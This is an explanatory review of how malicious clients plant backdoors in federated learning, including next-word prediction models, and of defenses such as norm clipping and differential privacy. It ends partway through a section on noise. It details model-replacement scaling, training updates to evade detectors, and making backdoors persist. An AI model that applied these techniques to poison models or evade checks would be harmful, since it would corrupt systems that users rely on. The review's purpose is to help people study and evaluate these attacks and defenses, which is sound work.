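# Defending federated and distributed learning against backdoors planted by malicious clients

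## How federated training works and where a backdoor can enter

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many parties without requiring them to hand it over. Each party (a "client") trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only an update, which is the difference between its trained parameters and the ones it received. A central server combines the updates into a new shared version, the global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), by 2021 Google was using federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting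 credit risk.

Because the data never leave the client, the server cannot easily tell whether a client trained honestly. A malicious client can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model receives a chosen kind of input. The model works normally on all other inputs.

### One round of FedAvg

The standard algorithm, Federated Averaging (FedAvg), runs in rounds. The server picks a random subset of the available clients and sends them the current global model. A phone is usually available only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Each selected client trains the model on its local data, often for several passes, using stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error. It then returns its update to the server. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the global model and starts the next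 round with a new random subset of clients. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, estimate that a typical phone deployment takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

McMahan and colleagues weight each client by how much data it holds. In terms of updates, their rule is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

where wₜ is the global model at round t, Δₖ is client k's update, nₖ is the number of training examples on client k, and n is the total number of examples across the clients in the round.

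Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 0.50, and three clients A, B and C hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. Training moves the parameter to 0.60 on A, 0.40 on B and 0.55 on C, so the updates are +0.10, −0.10 and +0.05. The average update, weighted by number of examples, is 0.1 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the new global value is 0.51. A real model may have millions of parameters, and the server computes the same sum for each one.

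If A lies and reports 9,100 examples, its weight jumps from 10% to 91% and the global value becomes 0.591, very close to where A's own training had left it. The server cannot count A's examples, so some security researchers give every client equal weight, which in this example yields about 0.517 whatever A reports. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also use equal weights in *BackFed*, a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks and defenses. They found that other papers still weight clients by reported examples, which is one of several reasons published results are hard to compare. Equal weights do not stop A from sending a much larger update. Scaling up an update until it overwrites the global model is called model replacement.

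### What counts as a backdoor, and as success

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in FL* (2023) defines a backdoored model by comparison with a clean one. Both models produce the same correct output on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains the trigger, the backdoored model produces the output the attacker chose, while the clean model's output is still correct.

The trigger can be a small pattern of pixels that the attacker stamps onto an image, or something already in the scene. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) call the second kind a semantic backdoor and give the example of an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. Nobody has to tamper with the image when the model is in use. They consider this kind more dangerous because it could, for example, make every car that runs the model read a particular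 billboard advertisement as a stop sign.

The main measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen output. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of backdoors that several clients plant together, excludes test inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class. If the target is "bird", labeling a bird with a trigger as "bird" is correct, so it isn't evidence that the attack worked. On a test set with ten equally common classes, counting such images would give a model with no backdoor an ASR of 10%.

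Even with the right count, a high ASR does not prove that anyone has poisoned the model. Dao and colleagues tested IBA, an attack that optimizes its trigger against the current global model, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. ASR reached up to 60% before the attacker began poisoning the training, because the optimized trigger could already fool a clean model. Attacks of this type should therefore be measured against the clean model's ASR.

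The other measure is main-task accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. An attacker has to keep it high, because an operator who sees it drop will not release the model. Defenders watch it too, since few operators would switch on a defense that blocks the backdoor but lowers accuracy by ten points.

A backdoor fades after the attack stops because honest clients keep training, and their correctly labeled examples gradually overwrite it. Dao and colleagues measure a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack stops in which ASR stays above 50%. When they used a fixed pixel pattern against plain FedAvg, ASR toward the end of the attack was similar on two datasets, 58% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. But the backdoor's lifespan was 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 and only 48 on FEMNIST. They also found that when the server is set to apply only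 a small fraction of each averaged update, the backdoor takes hold more slowly and then fades more slowly.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues set a lower bar, counting an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round. That bar seems too low for phone keyboards and similar products, where users don't receive the model that is still in training. Operators test a candidate model and release it in stages, so a backdoor that fades before release harms no users. Lian and colleagues distinguish exposure, when a backdoor works while malicious updates are still arriving, from persistence, when it still works after the last one. Of the 19 attack studies they reviewed, 12 report no attack-free period.

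### Clients whose data differ

Malicious updates are much harder to spot because honest updates mostly differ from one another. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client data are almost never IID, because one person's typing or photographs do not represent the whole population's. An update from a phone whose owner writes in a rare dialect looks odd next to the rest, and an update that carries a backdoor may look odd too.

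To simulate clients with different data, researchers divide an ordinary dataset unevenly, usually with the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. Its parameter α controls how uneven the proportions are. As α approaches zero, each client holds examples of only one class, and as α grows very large, all clients have the same mix of classes. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used this method to give 100 simulated clients 500 CIFAR-10 images each. With five clients per round, the accuracy of plain FedAvg dropped to around 35% on the most skewed splits, compared with 86% for a model trained on all the images in one place.

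The data can be split among clients in more than one way. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits each class separately. For one class, five clients might receive 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3% of the images, and the next class gets a new draw. Clients then differ in how much data they have as well as in which classes, so two papers that both report α = 0.5 may have simulated rather different populations. Papers also use different values of α. Dao and colleagues found backdoor papers using 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and Nguyen and colleagues found values from 0.01 to 10,000 across federated learning in general.

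A fixed α mainly changes class proportions and leaves out other differences between real clients, such as who takes part and when. Nguyen and colleagues warn that it can also make accuracy and stability look better than they would be in deployment. They recommend natural splits where these exist. FEMNIST, for example, groups handwritten characters by writer.

### Phones and organizations

Federated learning covers two quite different settings, cross-device and cross-silo. The figures below come from Avent et al. and Shejwalkar et al.

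| | Phones and other devices (cross-device) | Organizations (cross-silo) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Thousands to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | Typically 50 to 5,000 | Usually all |
| How often one client takes part | Probably once in a training task | Every round |
| Dropouts | 5% or more per round | Rare |

An attacker who controls one client has much more influence when there are few clients. One phone among a hundred million will probably never be sampled, whereas one hospital among ten contributes to every round and can adjust its attack as it watches the global model change. But hospitals and banks sign contracts and have professionals maintaining their software, and Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this makes a malicious organization unlikely. Attacks through organizations are therefore probably less common than attacks through phones, but more harmful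 when they happen.

Many papers assume that an attacker controls 25% or even 50% of clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out. They estimate that an attacker who breaks into phones and rewrites their updates could realistically compromise 0.01% of them, while one who only tampers with the data on them could compromise 0.1%. If the server samples 1,000 phones per round, 0.01% means one malicious client every ten rounds on average. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker controls 10% of clients. On CIFAR-10, their server samples 10 of 100 clients per round, which means one malicious client per round.

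Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded from these small shares that federated learning in production is highly robust, even with simple defenses. But they tested attacks meant to lower the model's overall accuracy, and their conclusion does not extend to backdoors, which need far less influence. In a simulated word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues got a backdoor to work half the time with 8 malicious clients, or 0.01% of participants, the same share that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as realistic.

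### The usual threat model

Most work on backdoors starts from roughly the assumptions that Bagdasaryan and colleagues set out. The attacker fully controls one or more clients, which may be legitimate devices that malware has taken over or, as *CARVY-FL* (2026) notes, fake clients that the attacker has enrolled. The attacker can change these clients' training data and how they train, edit the resulting parameters directly before sending them, and adapt all of this from round to round. Malicious clients can also work together. The attacker cannot alter the honest clients or the server's method of combining updates.

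The server is honest, meaning it follows the protocol. *FedSurrogate* (2026) adds that it may be curious and try to learn about clients' private data from what they send. Most clients are honest. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), for instance, allows at most 8 malicious clients out of 20.

Papers disagree about what data the server has. *Hammer and Anvil* allows the defender a small dataset, about 1% to 4% of all the training data, on the grounds that with much more the server could train the model alone. Dao and colleagues allow none, because they think a server that holds clean data contradicts the privacy promise that justifies federated learning. The choice matters in practice because many defenses test the model or the updates on clean examples.

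This differs from the older problem of poisoned training data. When a company collects a dataset and trains on it centrally, an attacker can slip in bad examples, usually once, before training starts. The company can still search the data, delete what looks wrong and retrain, and it knows that its own software did the training. A federated server has neither the data nor that assurance, and in many systems it cannot even see individual updates, because secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, reveals only their sum.

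Editing the update also lets an attacker push the model in directions that no training data would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. An attacker who edits the update can write 7 instead, a value that honest training software would never compute from any example. Averaging with other clients' updates also dilutes the effect of bad data on a few clients. In the word-prediction task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 400 malicious participants to reach the same 50% by poisoning data alone, 50 times as many as when the attacker controlled the updates.

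### Where a defense can act

A defense can be applied at four points in the process. One is on the client, where honest participants can train in a way that makes the model harder to backdoor, or add noise to the updates they send. Malicious clients will skip this step, so any defense here has to rely on the honest ones.

Before averaging, the server can compare the updates and throw out those that look suspicious. To do this, it has to see each update individually and tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual data.

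In the three-client example, the server could combine the updates by taking their median, +0.05, instead of their mean. The median would stay the same even if A sent +100 rather than +0.10. However, the median also ignores honest updates that are far from the middle, and it fails once malicious clients are the majority in a round.

Finally, the server can modify the global model after averaging, for example by adding noise to its parameters or by pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. Pruning again requires clean data that resemble the clients' own.

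Research has covered these options unevenly. Of the 17 defenses that Dao and colleagues implemented in BackFed, nine change the averaging rule, six look for anomalous updates, one repairs the model afterwards, and one runs on the client.

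## How a malicious update survives averaging

In the simplest attack on federated learning, a malicious client adds examples with the trigger and the attacker's chosen label to its ordinary data, trains as usual and sends the update. This works poorly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that averaging the update with many others cancels most of the backdoor and that the global model quickly forgets the rest. The attacker has to take part often, and even then the poisoning is slow. A single unscaled update failed to plant a backdoor.

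### Model replacement

Suppose a round has ten equally weighted clients and one of the global model's parameters is 1.0. The attacker controls one client and has trained a backdoored model in which this parameter is 1.5. The nine honest updates are close to zero. If the attacker sends an update of +0.5, the server divides it by ten and the parameter moves only to 1.05. If the attacker multiplies the update by ten and sends +5.0, the parameter moves to 1.5. Doing this for every parameter replaces the global model with the attacker's.

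To find the scaling factor in general, Bagdasaryan and colleagues start from this form of the averaging rule:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η / N) Σᵢ Δᵢ

Here N is the number of clients in the whole system, Δᵢ is the update from client i in this round, and η is the server's learning rate, which controls how much of the combined update the server applies. The attacker wants wₜ₊₁ to equal its own model X. Solving for the malicious update gives

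Δ_malicious = (N / η)(X − wₜ) − Σ_honest Δᵢ ≈ (N / η)(X − wₜ)

The attacker cannot see the honest updates but can usually ignore them, because they point in different directions and nearly cancel once the model is close to convergence. The scaling factor is therefore N/η. If the server applies the full average of m updates, η = N/m and the factor is m, which is ten in the example. If the server applies less of the average, the factor must be larger. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the server sampled 10 of 100 clients but applied only a tenth of their average, so the factor was 100.

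The approximation is worse early in training, when honest clients are all learning the same common patterns and their updates add up instead of canceling. In a word-prediction model trained for 10,000 rounds, backdoors from the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. The attacker doesn't need the exact factor, since backdoor accuracy was also high with smaller factors. An attacker who doesn't know N or η can also raise the factor from round to round and watch the result, so keeping the server's settings secret gives little protection.

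With full scaling, one malicious client selected in one round immediately brought backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without lowering main-task accuracy. For CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured backdoor accuracy on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of just three images held out of the attacker's training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the backdoor would work on new photographs.

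In the word-prediction test, 8 malicious clients out of 80,000 reached 50% backdoor accuracy, averaged over 100 rounds. The server sampled 100 participants per round, so on average it would select one of the eight clients about once in the whole test. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 400 clients for data poisoning alone, but its results section gives 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000 clients, which is 250 times as many as model replacement needed. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%.

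The weakness of model replacement is that it needs a large update. In the ten-client example, the scaled update is ten times as long as the original, so a server that limits update length would shrink it. But when the server selects several malicious clients in the same round, each can send a smaller update. Five clients that each send +1.0 move the parameter as far as one that sends +5.0.

### Semantic backdoors

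An attacker can choose who sets off a semantic backdoor, such as the racing stripe that makes the model label a car as a bird. A common trigger, like a car's color, will appear in photographs taken by people who know nothing of the attack, while a special hat or pair of glasses that only the attacker owns keeps the backdoor under the attacker's control. In a word-prediction model, the trigger is the beginning of a sentence. For example, the backdoored keyboard suggests "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". An attacker could use the same method to promote a brand or insult a competitor.

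An attacker can train such a backdoor on very few images. CIFAR-10 contains only 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of vertically striped walls, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues kept all of them out of honest clients' data. If honest clients do have similar images, the attack still succeeds, but the backdoor fades faster. The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one, probably because green cars are closer to what honest clients already have. Edge-case backdoors exploit this by using unusual inputs that honest clients rarely train on.

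The wording of the backdoor sentence also affects how conspicuous the update is. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured an update length of 53 for "pasta from Astoria is delicious". Changing "is" to the rarer "tastes" cut the length to 27, while changing "delicious" to the rarer "palatable" raised it to 90. An unusual beginning with a popular ending therefore needs the smallest change to the model. A limit on update length that stops one sentence may let another through, so it makes sense to test defenses on several sentences.

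Semantic backdoors are also hard to detect with tools that look for a pixel pattern. Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for a small patch that makes a model assign any image to one class. A semantic backdoor has no such patch, and a word-prediction model has tens of thousands of possible outputs, while a small image classifier may have ten.

### Training with the detector in mind

An attacker who knows how the server screens updates can train an update to pass. If the server checks only length, the attacker scales the update up to the permitted limit. To evade other checks, Bagdasaryan and colleagues add a term to the attacker's training objective that penalizes whatever the detector treats as abnormal, such as an unusual direction. The rest of the objective rewards accuracy on both ordinary and backdoor examples. They call this method constrain-and-scale and assume that the attacker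 knows the detector, a common assumption in security research.

The attack works because honest updates vary so much that the attacker only needs to stay within their range. In the paper's tests, the resulting models passed even a detector that compared each submitted model's direction with the global model's.

A good detector can weaken even an attack that it fails to catch, because evading it limits how the attacker trains. On CIFAR-10, the attacker trained slowly to stay close to the global model, and backdoor accuracy dropped soon after the attack before rising again. Faster training would have avoided the drop but made the update easier to detect. Detection rates against attackers who ignore the detector are a best case, and a defense paper that reports only those rates omits the harder test against attackers who try to evade it.

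### Backdoors that last

A backdoor may fade between the last malicious update and the model's release, because honest updates overwrite the parameters that store it. Later attacks try to prevent this. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that most of the change from honest training is concentrated in a small share of the parameters. The attacker finds the parameters that changed most in the previous round and trains the backdoor into the others.

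In a test on next-word prediction with Reddit posts, where the server clipped long updates, a backdoor planted in parameters that honest clients leave alone stayed above 50% accuracy for 67 rounds, compared with 11 for an ordinary attack. When the trigger was a single common word, which honest clients' updates would normally overwrite, the backdoor lasted 122 rounds, compared with 32 for the ordinary attack. In another test, noise added by the server shortened the backdoor's lifespan from 70 to 41 rounds, because noise also disturbs the parameters that honest clients leave alone.

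These lifespans may be overestimates. Dao and colleagues report that the Neurotoxin experiments used the same poisoned data for training and testing, so they do not show how well the backdoor works on new inputs. When Lian and colleagues adapted Neurotoxin for their image experiments, it did worse than an ordinary single attacker, although they caution that the original may be better tuned.

In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) studied how honest clients' data, instead of their parameters, affects how long a backdoor lasts. They replaced a CIFAR-10 model with one that labeled cars in front of striped walls as birds, then removed one class of image at a time from the honest clients' later training. The backdoor lasted much longer without ordinary car images and faded sooner without bird images, while removing any other class made little difference. Ordinary cars look like the poisoned images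 but have a different label, so training on them weakens the backdoor. Bird images have the attacker's target label, so training on them reinforces it.

Chameleon uses this by first training the model's internal representation to place poisoned car images close to bird images and far from ordinary car images. The attacker then trains the final classification step. When the server clipped updates, the striped-wall backdoor stayed above 50% for 1,106 rounds, while the best of three earlier attacks lasted 283. With racing stripes, which vary more in color and position, the figures were 264 and 70.

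Chameleon's advantage over Neurotoxin depends on how the data are divided among clients. In a test on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, Chameleon's backdoor lasted 661 rounds and Neurotoxin's 112 at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. At 0.5, where clients' data differ more, they lasted 261 and 230 rounds. A short training run on phones takes about 500 rounds, so a backdoor can last for the entire run, and waiting for it to fade is not a reliable defense.

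### Triggers that adapt to the model

The attacks described so far use a trigger that the attacker picks in advance. Newer attacks adjust the trigger to the model. A trigger that works perfectly on the attacker's local copy often works much less well after averaging, because the global model has changed. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) therefore prepares for a server that knows the trigger and tries to remove it. The attacker trains a second copy of the global model to classify images with the trigger correctly, then adjusts the trigger until it fools both copies.

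A3FL reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.75% on CIFAR-10 with one malicious client out of 100 and a server that clipped updates, while four earlier attacks reached at most 13.9%. With five malicious clients, its ASR was still above 80% a thousand rounds after the attack ended. But Dao and colleagues found an error in the official code that let poisoned images take values from −2 to 2, although real inputs could only range from 0 to 1. The attack could therefore use triggers that no real image could contain. It became significantly weaker once they fixed the error, so A3FL's published numbers are not a sound basis for judging a defense.

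In *IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues), the attacker trains a small neural network that makes a different, nearly invisible change to each image, so an inspector who compares poisoned images will find no shared patch. Once these changes fool the local model, the attacker gradually trains the backdoor into the global model, keeping each update close to the global model and using parameters that honest clients seldom change.

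On CIFAR-10, IBA kept 95% of its peak ASR 250 rounds after the attacker left, while a distributed attack with a visible trigger and no scaling kept 61%. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the figures were 99% and 39%. Part of this apparent durability may not come from a backdoor, because a trigger that already fools a clean model will keep working after the poisoning ends. Nguyen and colleagues report a backdoor accuracy of only 9.5% for their unattacked model, but Dao and colleagues measured up to 60%, so the result depends heavily on the trigger and the test.

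Both attacks also need more coordination than one with a fixed trigger, because malicious clients have to share the current trigger as it changes. IBA clients must also keep training until the trigger works well enough locally, which could make them slow to respond.

### Splitting the trigger among clients

An attacker with several clients can give each of them only part of the trigger. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each of four clients might train on images marked with one of four small bars. The attacker later puts all four bars on an image to activate the backdoor. In the original experiments, DBA was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than a single-attacker version using the full trigger. It became a standard test for defenses.

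That comparison changes two things at once, because the distributed attack splits the trigger and also uses more attackers. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 attack studies, none of which compared a split trigger with the full trigger using the same attackers, and ran this comparison themselves as part of 875 paired training runs. One version had a single attacker with the full trigger, another had four attackers who each had the full trigger, and a third had four attackers who each had one piece. The clients, data and order of selection were the same in all versions.

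Adding attackers raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every configuration and every repetition, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. The largest gains came with 14 attackers; with four, the largest was 64.6 points. When attackers had the same chance to tune their training for the split and full triggers, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points. On some small networks, the split trigger's ASR was 56 to 63 points lower when the attackers trained only as long as the full trigger needed. In the compact layout, longer training removed this gap.

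Lian and colleagues also recreated DBA's original setting, in which attackers send scaled updates one after another. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's attack success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who sent one update, in line with the published advantage. But four attackers who each used the full trigger beat that single attacker by 22.8 points, and one attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of DBA's reported strength therefore comes from the number of malicious updates. Operators probably benefit more from making fake clients hard to enroll than from anticipating how an attacker will divide a trigger.

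Where the trigger pieces go still matters. When they were close together in one corner of the image, as in DBA, the split trigger was 9.6 points behind the full one on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds. With one piece in each corner, it was 16.6 points ahead. The experiments don't show whether the difference comes from the distance between the pieces or their position in the image.

Splitting the trigger also changes what the model learns. In the study, the attacker had in effect planted several triggers, each of which worked on its own to some extent, and no model needed all the pieces to respond. In models trained on separate pieces, the best single piece had a median of 86% of the full trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. In 19 of 60 models, one piece alone reached an ASR of 80%.

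A defense test that uses only the full trigger can therefore miss a working backdoor. If a repair trains the model to ignore the four bars together, ASR for the full trigger will fall, but one bar alone might still activate the backdoor. Lian and colleagues checked 15 attack and defense papers and found none that had tested single pieces. In their own tests of three repair methods, no model lost the full trigger but kept a working piece, so this danger remains hypothetical. The layout did make a clear difference. After repair with Neural Cleanse, the backdoor with pieces in the corners still had an ASR of 58.4%, compared with 35.4% for a full trigger in the same layout. These results come from five repetitions per configuration and cover only visible patches on images, so they may not apply to semantic or optimized triggers.

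## Limiting each client's influence with clipping and noise

Model replacement works because plain averaging puts no limit on the length of an update. Norm clipping adds one. The server chooses a bound M, shrinks any update longer than M and leaves the rest alone:

Clip(Δ, M) = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all parameters. If an update is twice as long as the bound, the server halves every change in it, so the update keeps its direction.

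In the ten-client example, the attacker sent +5.0 to move a parameter from 1.0 to 1.5. With a bound of 1, the server cuts this to +1.0, which moves the parameter by at most 0.1 after averaging. Scaling then doubles the attacker's influence instead of multiplying it by ten. In a real model, the bound limits the length of the whole update, so the attacker has to divide that length among all the parameters the backdoor needs.

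The attacker can still shift the parameter gradually. If honest updates stay near zero, one client that sends +1.0 in five successive rounds moves the parameter to 1.5. Whether this works in practice depends on how much of the change honest clients undo in the meantime.

A server could also discard updates that exceed the length bound instead of shrinking them. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, treat the two as equivalent, because an attacker who knows the bound will send an update just within it. The attacker may well know the bound, because in the differentially private training that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested, the server sends it to every participant.

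### Choosing the bound

A good bound is close to the length of a typical honest update, which depends on the model, the data and the training settings. Honest updates also usually get shorter as the model converges, as Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL*, which presents a system that checks the length of updates while they stay encrypted. A fixed bound that suits the early rounds therefore lets an attacker send longer updates than honest clients do in later rounds. A bound that is too tight slows learning, because honest clients lose much of every update. This happened with a bound of 0.1 on handwritten digits and 1.0 on CIFAR-10.

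The server can instead set the bound from the updates in the current round. The average length is a poor basis because an attacker can raise it arbitrarily with one enormous update. The median is safe as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, but using it as the bound would shorten about half of all updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues decided against a median bound because it greatly reduced the global model's accuracy. Lycklama and colleagues multiplied the median by 1.5, which blocked backdoors on common inputs without slowing training. Their bound ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on the digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10, so a bound that works for one model may not work for another.

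### The dispute over rare inputs

Sun and colleagues reported the first encouraging results, using a digit classifier trained on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' 7s as 1s. One malicious client took part in every round and trained its update to stay within the length bound. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. A bound of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to each parameter weakened the backdoor further. This combination is called "weak differential privacy" because the noise is too small to give meaningful privacy.

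This test favored the defense in two ways. Honest clients could hold correctly labeled 7s from the targeted writers, so their training worked against the backdoor. Sun and colleagues also noted that their attack may not have been the best one possible within the bound.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, responded with edge-case backdoors, which use real but rare inputs (formally, inputs whose probability is above zero but below some small p). For CIFAR-10, they collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labeled them "truck". For a digit classifier, they took 7s from old Swedish church records and labeled them "1". For a tweet sentiment classifier, they took tweets praising the film director Yorgos Lanthimos and labeled them "negative".

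Such backdoors get past clipping partly because few honest examples contradict them. They may also need only a small change to the model. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for one layer of a network with weights W. The new weights W′ must give the same output as before on ordinary inputs and a different one on the attacker's inputs. They show that weights with both properties exist, and that the change is no larger than

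‖W′ − W‖ ≤ a√n / ρ

where n is the number of backdoor inputs and a is the size of the change to an input that would already fool the clean model. The quantity ρ measures how distinct the layer's responses to different inputs are. If the backdoor images closely resemble ordinary ones, ρ is small and the weights may have to change a lot. With unusual images ρ can stay large, so a short update may be enough. The proof requires at least as many neurons in the layer as there are examples, which is hard to satisfy with a large dataset, so it explains the mechanism better than it predicts how a real model will behave.

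In the experiments, the attacker took part once every ten rounds. Training normally on a mixture of ordinary and edge-case images was enough to get past clipping. An attacker who could also edit the training procedure kept the model within the permitted distance of the global model by pulling it back whenever it moved too far. With a carefully tuned distance, this attack got past all five defenses tested, including clipping and weak noise. Giving honest clients some of the Southwest images with the right label weakened the attack, but it remained fairly strong even when they held half of them.

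### What a bound stops

The two papers seem to contradict each other because they tested different backdoors. Lycklama and colleagues compared both kinds in the same system, with ordinary 7s and green cars as the common targets and European-style 7s and Southwest planes as the rare ones. Their digit task again had 3,383 clients with 30 per round, and their CIFAR-10 task had 100 clients with 40 per round. They used three attacks that adapt to the bound, including Neurotoxin.

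Without a bound, one client selected in one round could plant a backdoor on common inputs by scaling its update by a factor of 30 on the digits and 100 on CIFAR-10. Bounds of 4.0 and 5.0 stopped this for all three attacks. With a bound, a single malicious update also failed to plant a backdoor on rare inputs.

When one malicious client took part in every round, the median-based bound stopped the backdoor on common inputs but not the one on rare inputs. Without a bound, the backdoor on common inputs stayed above 95% accuracy on the digits and above 80% on CIFAR-10. Fixed bounds of 1.0 and 5.0 prevented it with hardly any loss of main-task accuracy, and the median-based bound kept it below 10% throughout training. Under the same median-based bound, the backdoor on rare inputs reached 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and after 500 on CIFAR-10. The model even memorized images of pure random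 noise in fewer than 100 rounds.

Clipping protects common inputs mainly against attackers who cannot alter the input when the model is in use. An attacker who can alter it can make a common input rare. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to ordinary images, backdoor accuracy under the clipping bound rose by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and 25 on CIFAR-10. Hardly any honest client has images with that pattern, so honest clients' training does not correct the backdoor.

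A clipping bound also protects less when more of the clients in a round are malicious. On the digits, the backdoor on common inputs had almost no success with up to 6.6% malicious clients per round but exceeded 50% accuracy with 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, it needed 50% malicious clients to reach that accuracy. With so many malicious clients, scaling up updates hardly matters, and attackers who only poisoned their data did at least 60% as well as those who edited their updates. Clipping thus removes much of the extra power that federated learning gives an attacker over ordinary data poisoning, but it does not stop the poisoning itself.

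Lycklama and colleagues consider this a large practical gain. Any attacker with a few phones may be selected once, but an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to be selected round after round, which in a large deployment means hundreds of thousands of devices. The argument is convincing for phones but not for hospitals or banks, where a single malicious client can mount the continuous attack.

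Better triggers also make a bound on update length less effective. *FTA* (2023), which describes an attack with a flexible trigger, tested a bound that the server recalculates each round by dropping the longest and shortest updates and averaging the length of the rest. This bound substantially weakened earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. It weakened the flexible-trigger attack much less, because that attack can fool the model with a much shorter update. On FEMNIST, the attack took longer to work, but its success rate eventually exceeded 98%.

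No choice of M closes this gap completely. *Hammer and Anvil* argues that any rule that lets the model learn from clients must accept sufficiently small deviations, and an attacker can keep its deviation that small.

### Noise and differential privacy

Clipping limits how far one client can move the model in a round. Differential privacy limits how much one client can change the outcome of the whole training process. Training satisfies client-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two groups of clients that differ in one client, and any set S of possible final models,

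Pr[first group's model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[second group's model is in S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The guarantee is meant to prevent anyone from working out whether a particular person took part. But S can be any set of models, including all those with a certain backdoor, and the guarantee holds whatever the client sends.

Suppose ε is 0.5, δ is negligible, and clean training would produce a model with the attacker's backdoor 1% of the time. One malicious client can raise that chance to at most 1.65%, since e^0.5 is about 1.65. For k malicious clients, the factor is e^(kε). Five clients could therefore raise the chance to up to about 12%. With ten, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts the attacker's chance of success.

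Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derived a similar limit for poisoned examples in ordinary, centralized training. They measure an attack by its expected cost J, for instance the model's average error in giving the attacker's chosen answers. If the attacker changes k training examples and δ is zero, then

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean)

With ε = 0.5, one poisoned example can reduce the cost to no less than 61% of its original value, and ten can reduce it to no less than 0.7%. The attacks in their experiments did less damage than this bound allows, so differential privacy may protect better than the formula guarantees, or a stronger attack may exist. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the result from single examples to whole clients and also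 used it to prove that individual predictions cannot change.

To provide the guarantee, the server clips each of the m updates in a round and adds random noise before dividing by m:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1/m) × (Σᵢ Clip(Δᵢ, M) + noise)

The noise in each parameter follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σM. The standard deviation is proportional to M because M is the most any one client can contribute. With ten clients, M = 1 and σ = 1, the noise typically moves a parameter by about 0.1, which is also the most the attacker can move it in one round.

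An attacker who participates in many rounds gains influence faster than the noise builds up. Over 100 rounds, pushes of 0.1 in the same direction add up to 10 if honest clients' updates don't counteract them. Random noise of the same size partly cancels and typically adds up to only about 1. Privacy accounting reflects this accumulation by adding to the total ε every round. By the simplest rule, 300 rounds at ε = 0.01 each give a total of 3. More careful methods give a lower total, but it still grows with the length of training. Weak differential privacy doesn't account for this growth, so its total ε ends up too large to guarantee much.

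### What the noise buys, and what it costs

In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) compared these defenses on handwritten digits. They simulated 2,400 clients. The server selected 1% of them each round, always including one attacker. The backdoor made the model read any digit with one white pixel in the corner as a 0. They measured the results after 300 rounds.

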